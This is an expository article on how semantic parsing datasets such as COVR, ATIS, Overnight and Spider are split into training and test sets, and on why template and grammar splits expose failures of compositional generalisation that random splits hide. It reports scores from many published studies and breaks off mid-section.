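# Template and grammar-based splits in semantic parsing: the failures that random test sets miss

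## Sentences, programs and ways of dividing a dataset

Semantic parsing is the task of translating a sentence into a formal program that a computer can run. For example, a parser can turn a question about flights into a query that a database runs to find the answer. The program may be in SQL, the standard database query language, in lambda calculus, or in a small language designed for a single dataset. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld et al., 2018) traces work on turning English questions into SQL back to the 1970s. Since the mid-2010s, many researchers have used sequence-to-sequence models, neural networks that read a sentence word by word and output a program symbol by symbol. These networks learn from a dataset of sentences paired with their correct programs.

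Researchers split the dataset into a training set and a test set. They train the parser on the training set, run it on the test set, and report the share of test examples it gets right. The meaning of that share depends on how they chose the test set, and the usual method, choosing it at random, is lenient.

### One request and its tree

*Structurally Diverse Sampling for Sample-Efficient Training and Comprehensive Evaluation* (Gupta, Singh and Gardner, 2022) uses the request "number of black dogs" as an example. The request comes from COVR, a computer-generated dataset of requests about animals of various colours and shapes. Its program is `count(filter(black, find(dog)))`, which runs from the inside out. `find(dog)` collects all the dogs in a scene, `filter` keeps the black ones, and `count` returns how many are left.

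The brackets and commas only record which symbol belongs under which, so the program can be drawn as a tree. The top symbol, `count`, has one child, `filter`. `filter` has two children, `black` on the left and `find` on the right, and `find` has one child, `dog`. The tree has five symbols and four parent-child links. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, also link neighbouring siblings, here `black` and `find`. A local structure is a small connected piece of such a tree, for instance `count` directly above `filter`.

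A sequence-to-sequence model outputs a program as a flat string, brackets included, and never operates on the tree itself. Jia and Liang (2016), in *Data Recombination for Neural Semantic Parsing*, defend this approach by citing earlier work in which networks reliably generated trees in linear form.

### New combinations of old parts

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues give an example from a university's course catalogue. If the training set contains "What courses does Professor Smith teach?" and "What courses meet on Fridays?", a good parser should handle "What courses that Professor Smith teaches meet on Fridays?", even if no training question has both conditions. This ability to handle new combinations of parts that occurred separately in training is called compositional generalisation.

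Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the neural network models of the day did not explain why. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested sequence-to-sequence models for this ability with SCAN, a dataset of simple commands such as "jump twice" that a network must turn into a series of actions.

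### A grammar that writes both sides

To hold out a combination on purpose, it helps to know how each example came about, and the surest way to know is to generate the examples. A synchronous grammar is a set of rules that build a sentence and its program together. Jia and Liang write each rule as X → ⟨α, β⟩, where X is a category, α is a piece of the sentence and β is the matching piece of the program. Both pieces may contain further categories, which act as blanks. Each blank in α has a partner in β, and the rule that fills one fills the other. Six rules are enough for a toy version of COVR, with Q for a whole request, S for a set of objects and A for an attribute:

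```
1.  Q → ⟨ number of S ,  count(S) ⟩
2.  Q → ⟨ there are S ,  exists(S) ⟩
3.  S → ⟨ A S ,  filter(A, S) ⟩
4.  S → ⟨ dogs ,  find(dog) ⟩
5.  A → ⟨ black ,  black ⟩
6.  A → ⟨ round ,  round ⟩
```

Every derivation starts from the pair ⟨Q, Q⟩ and replaces one pair of blanks at a time. For "number of black dogs" it takes four steps:

| Rule applied | Sentence so far | Program so far |
|---|---|---|
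| (start) | Q | Q |
| 1 | number of S | count(S) |
| 3 | number of A S | count(filter(A, S)) |
| 5 | number of black S | count(filter(black, S)) |
| 4 | number of black dogs | count(filter(black, find(dog))) |

Partner blanks can come in a different order on each side of a rule. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule for SCAN that pairs "X₁ after X₂" with X₂ X₁, because "walk after jump" means jumping first.

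Grammars generate unambiguous but stilted sentences, which researchers call canonical utterances. One example from COVR is "What is the number of black dog that is chasing mouse?"

### Eight examples, divided three ways

Rule 3 can apply to its own output, so the toy grammar also generates "number of round black dogs" and longer requests. The table lists eight of the grammar's pairs. Each of the last three columns marks the test examples for a different way of dividing them, and the unmarked examples in that column stay in training.

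| Sentence | Program | Random | Template | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| number of dogs | count(find(dog)) | | | |
| number of black dogs | count(filter(black, find(dog))) | test | test | |
| number of round dogs | count(filter(round, find(dog))) | | test | |
| number of round black dogs | count(filter(round, filter(black, find(dog)))) | | | |
| there are dogs | exists(find(dog)) | | | |
| there are black dogs | exists(filter(black, find(dog))) | | | test |
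| there are round dogs | exists(filter(round, find(dog))) | test | | test |
| there are round black dogs | exists(filter(round, filter(black, find(dog)))) | | | test |

A random split, also called an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") split, picks test examples purely by chance from the same pool as the training examples. Here it picked "number of black dogs" and "there are round dogs". Neither sentence occurs in training, but "number of round dogs" and "there are black dogs" do, and their programs differ from the test programs only in the adjective. A parser that had memorised those two programs, with a gap where the adjective goes, could fill the gap and score 100%. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues call this classification plus slot-filling. A random test set can also contain new combinations. Another draw might have picked "number of round black dogs", and no training program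 differs from its program only in the adjective. Such combinations become rare when a dataset repeats its common programs many times.

The template split, which Finegan-Dollak and colleagues introduced for database questions, prevents that shortcut. It starts with anonymisation, which replaces specific values with placeholders. `count(filter(black, find(dog)))` and `count(filter(round, find(dog)))` both become the program template `count(filter(VALUE, find(ENTITY)))`. The researchers then shuffle the templates instead of the examples, and all examples of a template go to the same side. The eight pairs have six templates. In the table, both examples of the template above are in the test set, and no training program has that template. The training programs still contain all its parts, though. The program for "number of round black dogs" has `count` above `filter`, and the one for "there are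 black dogs" has `filter` above `find`.

Bogin and colleagues devised the grammar split, which removes a chosen combination of two rules from training by sending every example whose derivation uses both to the test set. The table shows the result for rule 2, which produces `exists`, and rule 3, which produces `filter`. The training set still has `exists` in "there are dogs" and `filter` in three requests that begin with "number of", but none of its programs has `exists` above `filter`. The held-out requests use two of the six templates. A template split that held out two templates at random would pick exactly these two once in fifteen draws on average. With the thousands of templates in COVR, a random template split would practically never hold out exactly the templates that combine a given pair of rules.

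However, a grammar split requires a grammar. Nobody has one for questions that people made up themselves, such as the flight questions in the ATIS dataset, so researchers split those by template instead.

### Every test symbol must occur in training

Suppose the chosen pair had been rule 3 (`filter`) and rule 6 (`round`). Rule 6 never applies without rule 3, so all four requests with "round" would go to the test set, and the symbol `round` would not occur in any training program. A parser that then fails on "number of round dogs" may still be good at combining symbols, because it never had the chance to learn this one.

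Researchers therefore want a split to be solvable, which means that every symbol in the test programs also occurs somewhere in the training programs. Bogin and colleagues discard any split that fails this check, and Shaw and colleagues impose the same requirement on their own kind of split. Fodor and Pylyshyn had likewise separated vocabulary from syntax in people. Someone can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer", but this gap in vocabulary has no bearing on whether their grasp of syntax is systematic.

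Template splits do not guarantee that test examples can be solved from the training data unless someone checks. Shaw and colleagues measured the effect on Spider, a large collection of human-written questions with SQL programs. In their template split, 30.3% of the test examples contained a symbol absent from training. T5-Base, a pre-trained sequence-to-sequence model with 220 million parameters, got 53.9% of those examples right and 61.6% of the rest. It may have managed the unseen symbols because its input listed the names of the database's tables and columns, which it could copy. Without the list, its overall score on this split fell from 59.3% to 45.3%, a much larger loss than on a random split (82.0% to 76.5%). Missing symbols made the template split harder, but most of the drop from the random split would have remained without them, since the model scored some 20 points lower even on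 examples with no missing symbols.

A symbol can meet the solvability condition even when the training set gives a network little evidence of how it combines with other symbols. The most famous experiment in Lake and Baroni's paper is an example. The training set contained the bare command "jump" with its action, plus the other commands in all their combinations. The test set contained the combinations with "jump", and the best of their recurrent networks got 1.2% right. When they repeated the experiment with "turn left", the best network got 90.3%. Their explanation is that the action for turning left also appears in training with other commands, such as "walk left", whereas the jumping action appears only with the bare command.

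Those networks had no pre-training. In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) later fine-tuned the pre-trained model T5-Base on SCAN, and it scored 99.5% on the "jump" test. They also describe a stricter standard for a fair split, in which each rule is about as frequent in the test set as in training and only the combinations of rules differ.

Shaw and colleagues found signs of the same weakness in T5-Base on GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography. On a compositional split that ensured every symbol appeared at least once in training, 53% of the model's errors were on programs containing a symbol that appeared in exactly one training example. They do not say how common such programs were among its correct answers, so the figure is only suggestive.

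### What counts as correct

The usual measure is exact match, the share of predicted programs that are identical to the reference program. A prediction with one wrong symbol gets no credit. The main alternative, denotation match, compares the answers that the two programs return when run. Jia and Liang used exact match for ATIS, and denotation match for GeoQuery and for Overnight, a dataset of requests in several everyday domains. On GeoQuery's standard split, a parser by Shaw and colleagues that combines T5 with a grammar scored 2.1 points higher by denotation match than by exact match.

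Comparing answers can let a wrong program pass because it gives the right answer by chance. If every dog in the scene is black, `count(find(dog))` answers "number of black dogs" correctly. Exact match would catch the missing `filter`, so it is better suited to studying how programs fit together, provided that correct programs written differently from the reference are not marked wrong.

### Why a parser fails an example

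Once a split is solvable, a wrong answer can still have three quite different causes.

A test program may combine parts in a way that no training program did. For example, a parser may handle "there are dogs" and "number of black dogs" but write a wrong symbol under `exists` for "there are black dogs". This is a failure of composition, which template and grammar splits are designed to expose.

The wording may also be unclear. Some words are ambiguous. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues, for example, mention names in flight questions that could mean either a city or an airport. In other cases, the difficulty is alignment, or working out which words correspond to which symbols. The symbol `jfk` cannbe derived from the spelling of "kennedy airport", and Jia and Liang gave their parser a separate dictionary for such phrases. In Schema2QA, a generated dataset of questions about people and their jobs,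 Bogin and colleagues found a request that lacks the information needed to parse it correctly. It asks for people "that have alger lake, mi", and the reference program looks for that place in the work location field. The request does not indicate that field, so skill at combining parts will not help.

The third cause is a scoring fault, where the parser's program is correct but exact match rejects it. For example, `filter(round, filter(black, find(dog)))` and the same program with the filters swapped return the same dogs, but they are different strings. In Overnight, Bogin and colleagues found that the people who reworded the requests had sometimes changed the order of the conditions. The models mostly followed the new order, while the reference programs kept the old one. The researchers now sort the conditions before comparing programs, and for Schema2QA they also remove a redundant call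 to a counting function. The reference programs can also be inconsistent. In GeoQuery, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues found 17 groups of equivalent questions with different SQL programs.

Unclear wording and scoring faults should lower a parser's score on both random and compositional test sets. Bogin and colleagues therefore used only datasets on which models score highly under a random split, and attributed the errors that appeared under a compositional split to composition.

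## ATIS and other database questions: splitting by query instead of by question

ATIS (Air Travel Information System) is a collection of questions that people asked to book flights, the first of them in 1990. Annotators wrote a program for each question by hand. Because no grammar generated the questions, ATIS allows template splits but not grammar splits.

### Flight questions in two languages

The programs in ATIS exist in more than one language, and the choice of language changes the results a great deal. One of them is lambda calculus, a notation from logic. Gupta and colleagues give the example "a flight on continental airlines leaving boston and going to denver". In ordinary mathematical symbols, its program is:

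```
λx. flight(x) ∧ airline(x, continental) ∧ from(x, boston) ∧ to(x, denver)
```

λx makes x the unknown, and ∧ means "and", so the program describes every x that is a flight, belongs to Continental, leaves Boston and goes to Denver. Each condition matches a phrase in the question.

The SQL programs are longer, because the flight database spreads its information over many tables. Herzig, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Pre-trained Models Using Intermediate Representations*, use the question "Show me the airlines from SFO". Without the aliases that the dataset gives its tables, the query is:

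```
SELECT DISTINCT airline.airline_code
FROM   airline, airport, flight
WHERE  airport.airport_code = "SFO"
  AND  flight.airline_code = airline.airline_code
  AND  flight.from_airport = airport.airport_code
```

The first line and the condition with "SFO" correspond to words in the question. The last two conditions are joins, which match rows in one table with rows in another. The question doesn't mention a table of flights, but the query needs one to connect airlines to airports. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues counted an average of 6.4 tables per query in ATIS, including repeats, compared with 1.4 in GeoQuery.

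### Many questions for each query

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues rewrote the queries of several datasets in one consistent SQL style, so that queries differing only in layout became identical. They then anonymised the queries and counted the distinct ones. ATIS has 5,280 questions but only 947 distinct queries, an average of 5.6 questions per query.

The same researchers built Advising, a dataset of questions about university courses. It has 4,570 questions and 211 queries, or almost 22 questions per query. Many questions share a query because the researchers collected paraphrases of each original question and then put randomly chosen courses, departments and teachers into each paraphrase. For example, "For next semester, who is teaching EECS 123?" could become "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?", which has the same template.

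The usual split of such datasets assigns each question separately to the training or test set. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues call this a question split. It allows the slot-filling shortcut, since the question about EECS 123 may be in the training set and the one about MATH 456 in the test set.

"Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology" keeps the usual question split and adds the template split, which it calls a "query split", as a second test. If a dataset covers everything that users will ever want to know, a question split measures what matters in practice, which is whether the parser copes with different ways of asking. It gives much less information about requests that nobody thought to include, and the query split is meant to test those.

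### A parser that cannot write a new query

To find out how far memorised templates and slot-filling would go, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues built a parser that uses only these two methods. It first collects all the templates in the training set. A bidirectional recurrent network then labels each word in the question as either unused or the filler of a particular slot. In "flights from Boston to Denver", it should label the two cities as slot fillers and the other words as unused. A second, smaller network uses the first network's representation of the whole question to pick one template from the list. The parser then inserts the slot fillers into that template to complete the query.

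This slot-filling baseline can only produce templates that appear in the training set, so it necessarily scores zero on a query split. Its score on a question split shows how much a parser can achieve without being able to compose queries.

The researchers compared it with networks that write SQL symbol by symbol. The strongest of these on ATIS uses attention, which gives each word of the question a weight at every step of the output. It can also output a copy symbol, which the system replaces with the question word that has the highest weight. This lets the network use names that were not in its training data.

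The table gives accuracy in percent. The "ceiling" column is the score that the slot-filling baseline would reach if it always picked the right template from the training set and filled every slot correctly.

| Dataset | Questions | Queries | Slot-filling, question split | Slot-filling ceiling | Copying model, question split | Copying model, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 4,570 | 211 | 80 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
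| ATIS | 5,280 | 947 | 46 | 69 | 51 | 32 |
| GeoQuery | 877 | 246 | 57 | 78 | 71 | 20 |
| Restaurants | 378 | 23 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Scholar | 817 | 193 | 52 | 84 | 59 | 5 |
| Academic | 196 | 185 | 0 | 11 | 81 | 74 |
| IMDB | 131 | 89 | 0 | 47 | 26 | 9 |
| Yelp | 128 | 110 | 1 | 25 | 12 | 4 |

On the Advising question split, the slot-filling baseline beat every network that could in principle write new queries. On ATIS it scored 46%, while two earlier parsers scored 45% and 46%. Accuracy on a question split therefore cannot show whether a parser composes queries or only looks them up.

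The first five datasets in the table come from research on language processing, and their ceilings range from 69% to 100%, with ATIS the lowest. Roughly three in ten of the ordinary ATIS test questions need a query that does not appear in the training set, so even its question split involves some composition.

The copying model's scores all fall on the query split, from 70% to 0% on Advising. The size of the drop on GeoQuery is less certain, because the researchers counted 56 correct outputs out of 182 in their error analysis, which is 31% rather than the reported 20%.

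Academic, IMDB and Yelp come from database research, and each has close to one question per query. With so few repeated queries, a question split is nearly a query split, and the slot-filling baseline fails on both splits. Academic differs from the other two because the copying model still got 74% on its query split.

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues tested whether the lack of repetition explained this success. They cut four of the repetitive datasets to one question per query, and accuracy on the query split stayed the same or fell. They suspect that Academic's wording explains the success instead. Every question starts with "return me", names the wanted field and then adds any conditions one after another, much as the query does.

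### What the copying model wrote instead

The researchers also sorted the copying model's outputs by type. The counts for Advising and ATIS differ sharply:

| Output | Advising, question split | Advising, query split | ATIS, question split | ATIS, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 369 | 5 | 227 | 111 |
| Right template, wrong name or value | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| A different known template | 43 | 675 | 94 | 68 |
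| A query that matches no known template | 79 | 25 | 122 | 162 |
| Total | 501 | 705 | 444 | 347 |

On Advising's query split, 675 of the network's 705 outputs were queries that the dataset already contained for another question. The network could generate new queries, but after training on so much repetition it behaved almost exactly like the slot-filling baseline.

On ATIS, only 68 of 347 outputs were of this kind. Another 162 matched no known template. These ranged from a query with a stray comma to a recombination of pieces from several training queries. A parser has to recombine pieces to succeed on a query split, but most of the parser's recombinations were wrong.

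In both datasets and on nearly every split, the model reused a known query when the correct one was short and wrote a new one when it was long. On ATIS, the correct outputs were longer on average on the query split than on the question split (69 symbols against 55). Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suggest that a long query leads the network to recombine, which gives it a chance of being right. Scholar does not fit this pattern, although the model got only 17 of its query-split examples right.

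### Better parsers and the relative gap

These were fairly basic networks. Oren, Herzig and colleagues (2020) asked in *Improving Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* whether techniques that raise ordinary accuracy also help with new templates. They removed duplicate pairs from four of the datasets, replaced the values in questions and queries with placeholders, and made a random split and a template split of about the same size for each dataset. For ATIS, the random test set has 402 examples and includes 65 templates that don't appear in training. The template test set has 375 examples, and none of its 148 templates appear in training.

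To compare parsers of different overall quality, they measured the share of the random-split score that a parser loses on the template split:

```
relative gap = 1 − (exact match on template split / exact match on random split)
```

Their baseline, a recurrent network with attention, scored 70.5% on ATIS's random split and 12.3% on its template split, a relative drop of about 83% (1 − 12.3/70.5). On Advising, the scores were 90.0% and 0.1%.

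Three changes helped on ATIS. One was to represent the question's words with ELMo, a pre-trained network whose representation of a word depends on the sentence. This alone raised the template-split score to 21.1%. Another, which gave 28.3%, was to train the attention weights directly. A separate tool estimated which question words correspond to which program symbols, and training penalised the parser for putting attention weight on other words.

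The third change, coverage, keeps a running total of the attention each word has received. A test question may differ from a training question by only a few words, and a network that has memorised the training query can ignore those words. The running total gives the network a record of the words it has not yet used. Coverage and ELMo together reached 34.4% on the query split, the best result for that split on ATIS, compared with 74.5% on the random split, a relative gap of 54%.

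Adding the attention training to this combination shrank the relative gap further, to 52%, but only because the random-split score dropped from 74.5% to 71.0%. The template-split score barely changed, going from 34.4% to 34.3%. A parser can narrow the relative gap by getting worse at ordinary questions, so the gap means little without both scores.

Oren and colleagues also found that parsers reuse known queries. Across the four SQL datasets, 75.7% of the baseline's errors on new templates were templates from the training set. With ELMo and coverage, this share fell to 40.5%. It was only 26.2% for a parser that builds its output from SQL grammar rules instead of writing one symbol after another. But most of the many new queries that parser produced were wrong, and it scored an average of only 14.1% on the template splits, against 25.4% for the best of the others.

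Some queries were scored as errors even though they meant the same as the reference. This was true of 4 of 30 sampled errors from the parser with ELMo on the template split, and 6 of 30 sampled baseline errors on the random split. Equivalent queries therefore lowered the parsers' scores on both splits, and these small samples don't suggest that they cause the gap.

### The exception: logical forms

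All these results concern SQL. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues repeated their comparison on ATIS and GeoQuery with logical forms, which are programs in a logical notation such as lambda calculus. They retrained two versions of Jia and Liang's parser and found that the choice of split had limited impact, whether they scored the parsers by their programs or by their answers. They don't report the scores.

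The researchers attribute this to logical forms staying closer to the wording of the question than SQL queries do. "What flights do you have from bwi to sfo" and "i need a reservation from bwi to sfo" express the same wish and have the same SQL query, but only the first has the condition `flight(x)` in its logical form, because only the first mentions flights. The researchers think that programs that follow the wording this closely are more compositional, and that a network trained on them learns more about how to compose.

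The same example also suggests a less favorable explanation for the score on the template split. Two logical forms that differ by one condition count as two templates, so the split may put one in the test set and leave a nearly identical example in training. In SQL, the two questions share a template and always stay on the same side of the split. Both this overlap and the logical forms' closeness to the wording would raise the score on the template split, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

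Zheng and Lapata (2020), in *Compositional Generalization via Semantic Tagging*, provide the missing numbers, though not for a random split. They tested the same kinds of network on template splits in both languages:

| Network | ATIS, lambda calculus | ATIS, SQL | GeoQuery, lambda calculus | GeoQuery, SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 56.2 | 28.0 | 49.8 | 48.5 |
| Transformer | 51.2 | 23.0 | 39.8 | 53.9 |
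| LSTM with pre-trained RoBERTa | 57.5 | 28.6 | 54.4 | 58.8 |

The comparison is not exact, since the held-out templates differ between the languages and the lambda-calculus questions had extra preparation. On ATIS, though, every network scored about twice as high with lambda calculus. On GeoQuery, lambda calculus barely helped the LSTM and hurt the other two networks.

Zheng and Lapata point to ATIS's many joins as the cause, since the joined columns generally match no word in the question. GeoQuery's queries rarely need to connect more than one or two tables, so lambda calculus has less to leave out. This explanation fits better than the idea that logic is simply easier to compose than SQL, because that advantage should appear in both datasets.

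Results from their own parser give some support to this. The parser labels each word of the question with a program symbol, such as a column name, then uses these labels to write the program. For the LSTM, the labels raised the score on ATIS from 56.2% to 62.1% in lambda calculus but only from 28.0% to 29.1% in SQL, where no word could be labeled with a join column. On GeoQuery's SQL, which has few joins, they raised it from 48.5% to 63.6%.

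### Taking the joins out of SQL

Herzig and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing the language in which the parser writes. In their method, a first network produces a simplified query that omits whatever the question does not express. For the airlines from San Francisco, this is:

```
SELECT DISTINCT table.airline_code FROM alias
WHERE table.airport_code = "SFO"
```

This sketch omits the list of tables and both joins, and replaces each table name with a dummy word. A second network takes the question and the sketch as input and generates the full SQL query. Both networks are copies of T5-Base, with no changes to the architecture. Herzig and colleagues also shortened the table aliases, which a simple program can restore afterwards.

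When T5-Base wrote ATIS's SQL directly, it scored 58.6% on the random split and 32.9% on the template split. When it wrote the simplified language instead, it scored 59.3% and 47.8%. The gap between the splits fell from about 26 points to less than 12, so a large part of the loss on new templates came from the form of the output. The score rose by only 0.7 points on the random split, where the model could reuse whole familiar queries, including their join patterns.

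One example shows how the sketch helps. For a question about an airline's arrivals in a city, T5-Base alone defaulted to the common pattern of a flight between two cities and forced the given values into it. With the simplified language, it first wrote a short query with one city and one airline, which the second network completed correctly.

The gains on the other datasets were smaller. On Scholar, a dataset of questions about academic publications, the template-split score rose only from 18.1% to 20.0%, while the random-split score was above 70%. On GeoQuery, the two splits differed little to begin with. T5-Base writing ordinary SQL already scored 79.7% on the template split and 80.6% on the random one.

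The method also depended on pre-training. Herzig and colleagues tested a smaller version of T5 with and without it, averaging scores over the SQL template splits. The simplified language raised the average from 41.8% to 46.5% with pre-training but lowered it from 33.7% to 21.9% without. More parameters did not help on ATIS. A T5 with 3 billion parameters scored 29.7% with ordinary SQL and 28.5% with the simplified language, both below T5-Base's corresponding scores.

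### A smaller drop in lambda calculus

In their 2022 study, Bogin and colleagues made five template splits of the lambda-calculus version of ATIS, each holding out a random 20% of the templates. On average, this left 920 templates for training and 229 for testing. They kept at most ten test examples per template so that a few common requests could not dominate the score.

They fine-tuned four pre-trained models on these splits. BART, like T5, is a pre-trained sequence-to-sequence model.

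| Model | Exact match on ATIS template splits (%) |
|---|---|
| BART-Base | 76.0 |
| T5-Large | 77.6 |
| T5-Base | 78.4 |
| BART-Large | 78.9 |

These scores are far above anything on ATIS's SQL template splits. It is harder to say how far they fall below random-split scores. Bogin and colleagues chose datasets with high random-split scores but give no figure for ATIS. Gupta and colleagues ran BART-Base on random and template splits of the same 5,037 examples and published the results as curves for training sets of different sizes.

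*Compositional Generalisation with Structured Reordering and Fertility Layers* (2022) reports the closest published score, 87.0% for BART-Base on ATIS's standard test set. The comparison is imperfect because that paper uses FunQL, a language of nested functions without variables. If the two languages are about equally hard, BART-Base scored about 11 points lower on new templates, a relative gap of about 13%, compared with 54% for Oren and colleagues' best SQL parser.

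BART-Base's score fell to 19.0% when the same work tested it on a length split, with fewer than four conditions in each training program and more than four in each test program. The small drop on the template split therefore does not mean that the model can build any flight query from familiar parts. A random template split is easier because many lambda-calculus programs for flights are lists of conditions, and a test template may match a training template except for one added or missing condition.

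*Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2023) reuses Gupta and colleagues' template splits of ATIS to test models that are given a few solved examples in their prompt.

### Masking table and column names too

How new a held-out template is depends on which parts of the query the placeholders replace. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues replaced values such as city names but kept the names of tables and columns. In Zheng and Lapata's example from GeoQuery, the query for "What is the density of Texas?" selects the column `density` from the table of states, and the query for "How many people live in Washington?" selects `population` from the same table, with the same kind of condition on the state's name. The two queries differ only in a column and a value, but they have different templates, so one may be in the training set and the other in the test set.

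Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, fixed this by masking table and column names as well. Both questions then have the template `SELECT ATTRIBUTE FROM TABLE WHERE ATTRIBUTE = VALUE`, so they must stay on the same side of the split. As a result, every test query has a structure that no training query has.

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues had counted such structures, which they called patterns, in 2018, but did not split by them. ATIS's 947 queries follow 751 patterns, so the stricter definition would merge relatively few of its templates. GeoQuery's 246 queries follow only 98 patterns, and one pattern accounts for 327 of its 877 questions. Many of GeoQuery's "new" test templates may therefore have been structures already seen in training with a different column, which could help explain why T5-Base's score dropped so little on them.

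Oren and colleagues also tried a stricter split of this kind, removing all table and column names from the SQL templates of their four datasets before dividing them. Average accuracy on the development sets, which researchers use for checks before the final test, fell from 14.5% to 9.8%.

Somov and Tutubalina applied their split to PAUQ, a corrected version of Spider, and used the same databases in training and test. They counted a query as correct if it returned the right answer. Fine-tuned versions of T5 and Llama 3 got between 67.3% and 73.8% right. GPT-4, with five similar solved examples in its prompt, got 86.0%. They did not run a random split of the same data, so the size of any drop is unknown. The scores are also not comparable with exact-match scores on ATIS.

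The stricter definition also has a drawback, because it leaves out one kind of composition. A parser that has learned the structure of the density question and separately learned the word for `population` still has to combine them. Zheng and Lapata use simple sentences to distinguish this ability from understanding new structures. Someone who knows "Monkeys like bananas" may go on to understand "Cats like fish", which puts new words into a known structure. "Cats like fish that like water" also needs a new structure.

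Their labelling method helped with new words in known structures but not with new structures. On GeoQuery in lambda calculus, their LSTM parser predicted the program symbols with 86.2% accuracy, yet only 52.1% of its finished programs were correct. A split that masks only values includes both kinds of test example, while one that also masks tables and columns includes only new structures.

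## Overnight: the same programs in generated and in human wording

A parser that fails on a new ATIS template may have had trouble with the new combination, the wording of the question, or both. Overnight helps separate these causes because it pairs each program with a canonical utterance generated by a grammar and several human paraphrases. Researchers can therefore change the wording while keeping the programs and the split the same.

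### From a word list to a paraphrase

In *Building a Semantic Parser Overnight*, Wang, Berant and Liang (2015) wanted to build parsers for new domains, such as a database of publications, that had no user questions yet, so they started from the programs and collected the questions afterwards.

The person building the parser first spends about half an hour writing a small lexicon. It gives one phrase for each property in the database, such as "publication date" for `publicationDate`. It also lists entity types, such as "article", and two sample entities of each type. A synchronous grammar, the same for every domain, then combines these phrases. Its rules cover comparisons, counting, superlatives, negation, "and" and "or".

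The programs are in lambda DCS, a logical language that works with sets. `type.article` is the set of all articles, and `publicationDate.1950` is the set of everything published in 1950. The symbol ⊓ keeps only what two sets have in common. One of Wang and colleagues' examples takes three steps:

| Step | Phrase | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a type from the lexicon into a noun phrase | article | type.article |
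| Put a property and a value into "whose ... is ..." | whose publication date is 1950 | publicationDate.1950 |
| Attach the condition to the noun phrase | article whose publication date is 1950 | type.article ⊓ publicationDate.1950 |

A person then rewords the result. In *Symbolic Priors for RNN-based Semantic Parsing*, Xiao, Dymetman and Gardent (2018) give the paraphrase "Articles published in 1950". The program stays the same, but a parser has to connect `publicationDate` with "published in" instead of "publication date".

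Wang and colleagues limited the depth of the programs and blocked senseless combinations such as "article that cites 2004". They showed each canonical utterance to ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They collected 18,032 responses and had 12,602 examples in seven domains after removing duplicates. They added an eighth domain, recipes, in the 24 hours before their submission deadline. *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers* (2021) gives a total of 13,682 examples for all eight domains.

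Wang and colleagues checked 20 examples in each domain and found that 17% of the paraphrases were inaccurate. One worker turned "player that has the least number of team" into a request for the player with the lowest jersey number. Another turned a three-star restaurant into a hotel. A parser that translates such a paraphrase faithfully gets no credit, so human wording lowers scores on any split.

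### Most test programs were already in the training set

Wang and colleagues' parser uses the grammar to generate candidate programs, then picks the one whose canonical utterance best matches the request. They tested it on a random 20% of the examples and counted a program as correct if it returned the right answer. The parser got 58.8% right on average.

Each program in Overnight has about eight paraphrases, according to *Unsupervised Dual Paraphrasing for Two-stage Semantic Parsing* (2020). If each paraphrase has an 80% chance of going into the training set, the chance that a test paraphrase has none of the other seven there is about 1 in 78,000. As this suggests, Xiao and colleagues found that the training set contained most of the test programs, which made the task "close to a classification process". A parser doesn't even need slot-filling for those test examples, because the complete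 program, including names, is in the training set.

They therefore made a new version of the dataset, Overnight+, in which all paraphrases of a program go to the same side of the train-test split. Wang and colleagues' parser averaged 46.2% answer accuracy on the seven Overnight+ domains, compared with 57.1% on the same domains under the random split. The real drop is probably larger, because the parser still used word alignments computed from the old training set, which included most of the new test programs.

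Overnight+ is not a clean test of composition, however. Xiao and colleagues also added names that the training set lacks. For "what position is shaq oneal", a recurrent network wrote a program about Kobe Bryant, because Shaq's name never occurred in training. That network averaged 34.5%, and 48.8% when the researchers steered it towards names and dates in the request. The split also treats programs with different values as different programs, so "articles published in 1950" could be in the training set and the same request for 2004 in the test set.

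### Template splits in both wordings

The template splits that Bogin and colleagues made in 2022 remove this overlap. Gupta and colleagues count eleven domains in the version of Overnight in use by then. Bogin and colleagues left out the regular-expression domain because of technical problems and made five splits of each of the others. Each split holds out 20% of a domain's templates for testing, with an average of 43.9 templates for training and 10.8 for testing. The splits are identical for both wordings, so the two columns below differ only in the sentences. The scores are exact-match percentages.

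| Model | Generated wording | Human wording | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 59.0 | 23.6 | 35.4 |
| T5-Large | 62.3 | 27.4 | 34.9 |
| BART-Base | 60.4 | 27.8 | 32.6 |
| BART-Large | 60.3 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| BERT with an LSTM decoder | 50.8 | 20.5 | 30.3 |

The last model combines BERT, a pre-trained network that reads the request, with a recurrent network that writes the program and can copy words from the request.

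Even with generated wording, the four T5 and BART models got about four in ten examples wrong. They did better on ATIS's template splits (76.0% to 78.9% correct), although people wrote the ATIS questions. One likely reason is that an Overnight training set has only 44 templates, compared with 920 for ATIS, so models have far fewer combinations to learn from.

With so few templates, the score also depends heavily on which ones a split holds out. When Bogin and colleagues held out 30% of Overnight's templates in a separate experiment, the average score was 54.2%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points across splits and models. The averages in the table are steadier because they cover fifty splits. They may be slightly too high, since the researchers had no development set and used the test set to decide when to stop training.

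### Conditions in a different order

The scores for human wording would be lower still if Bogin and colleagues had not sorted the conditions before comparing programs. One example is the paraphrase "find an 800 sq ft housing unit posted on january 2", which mentions the size first, although the reference program starts with the date. In simplified form, the reference and a typical prediction are:

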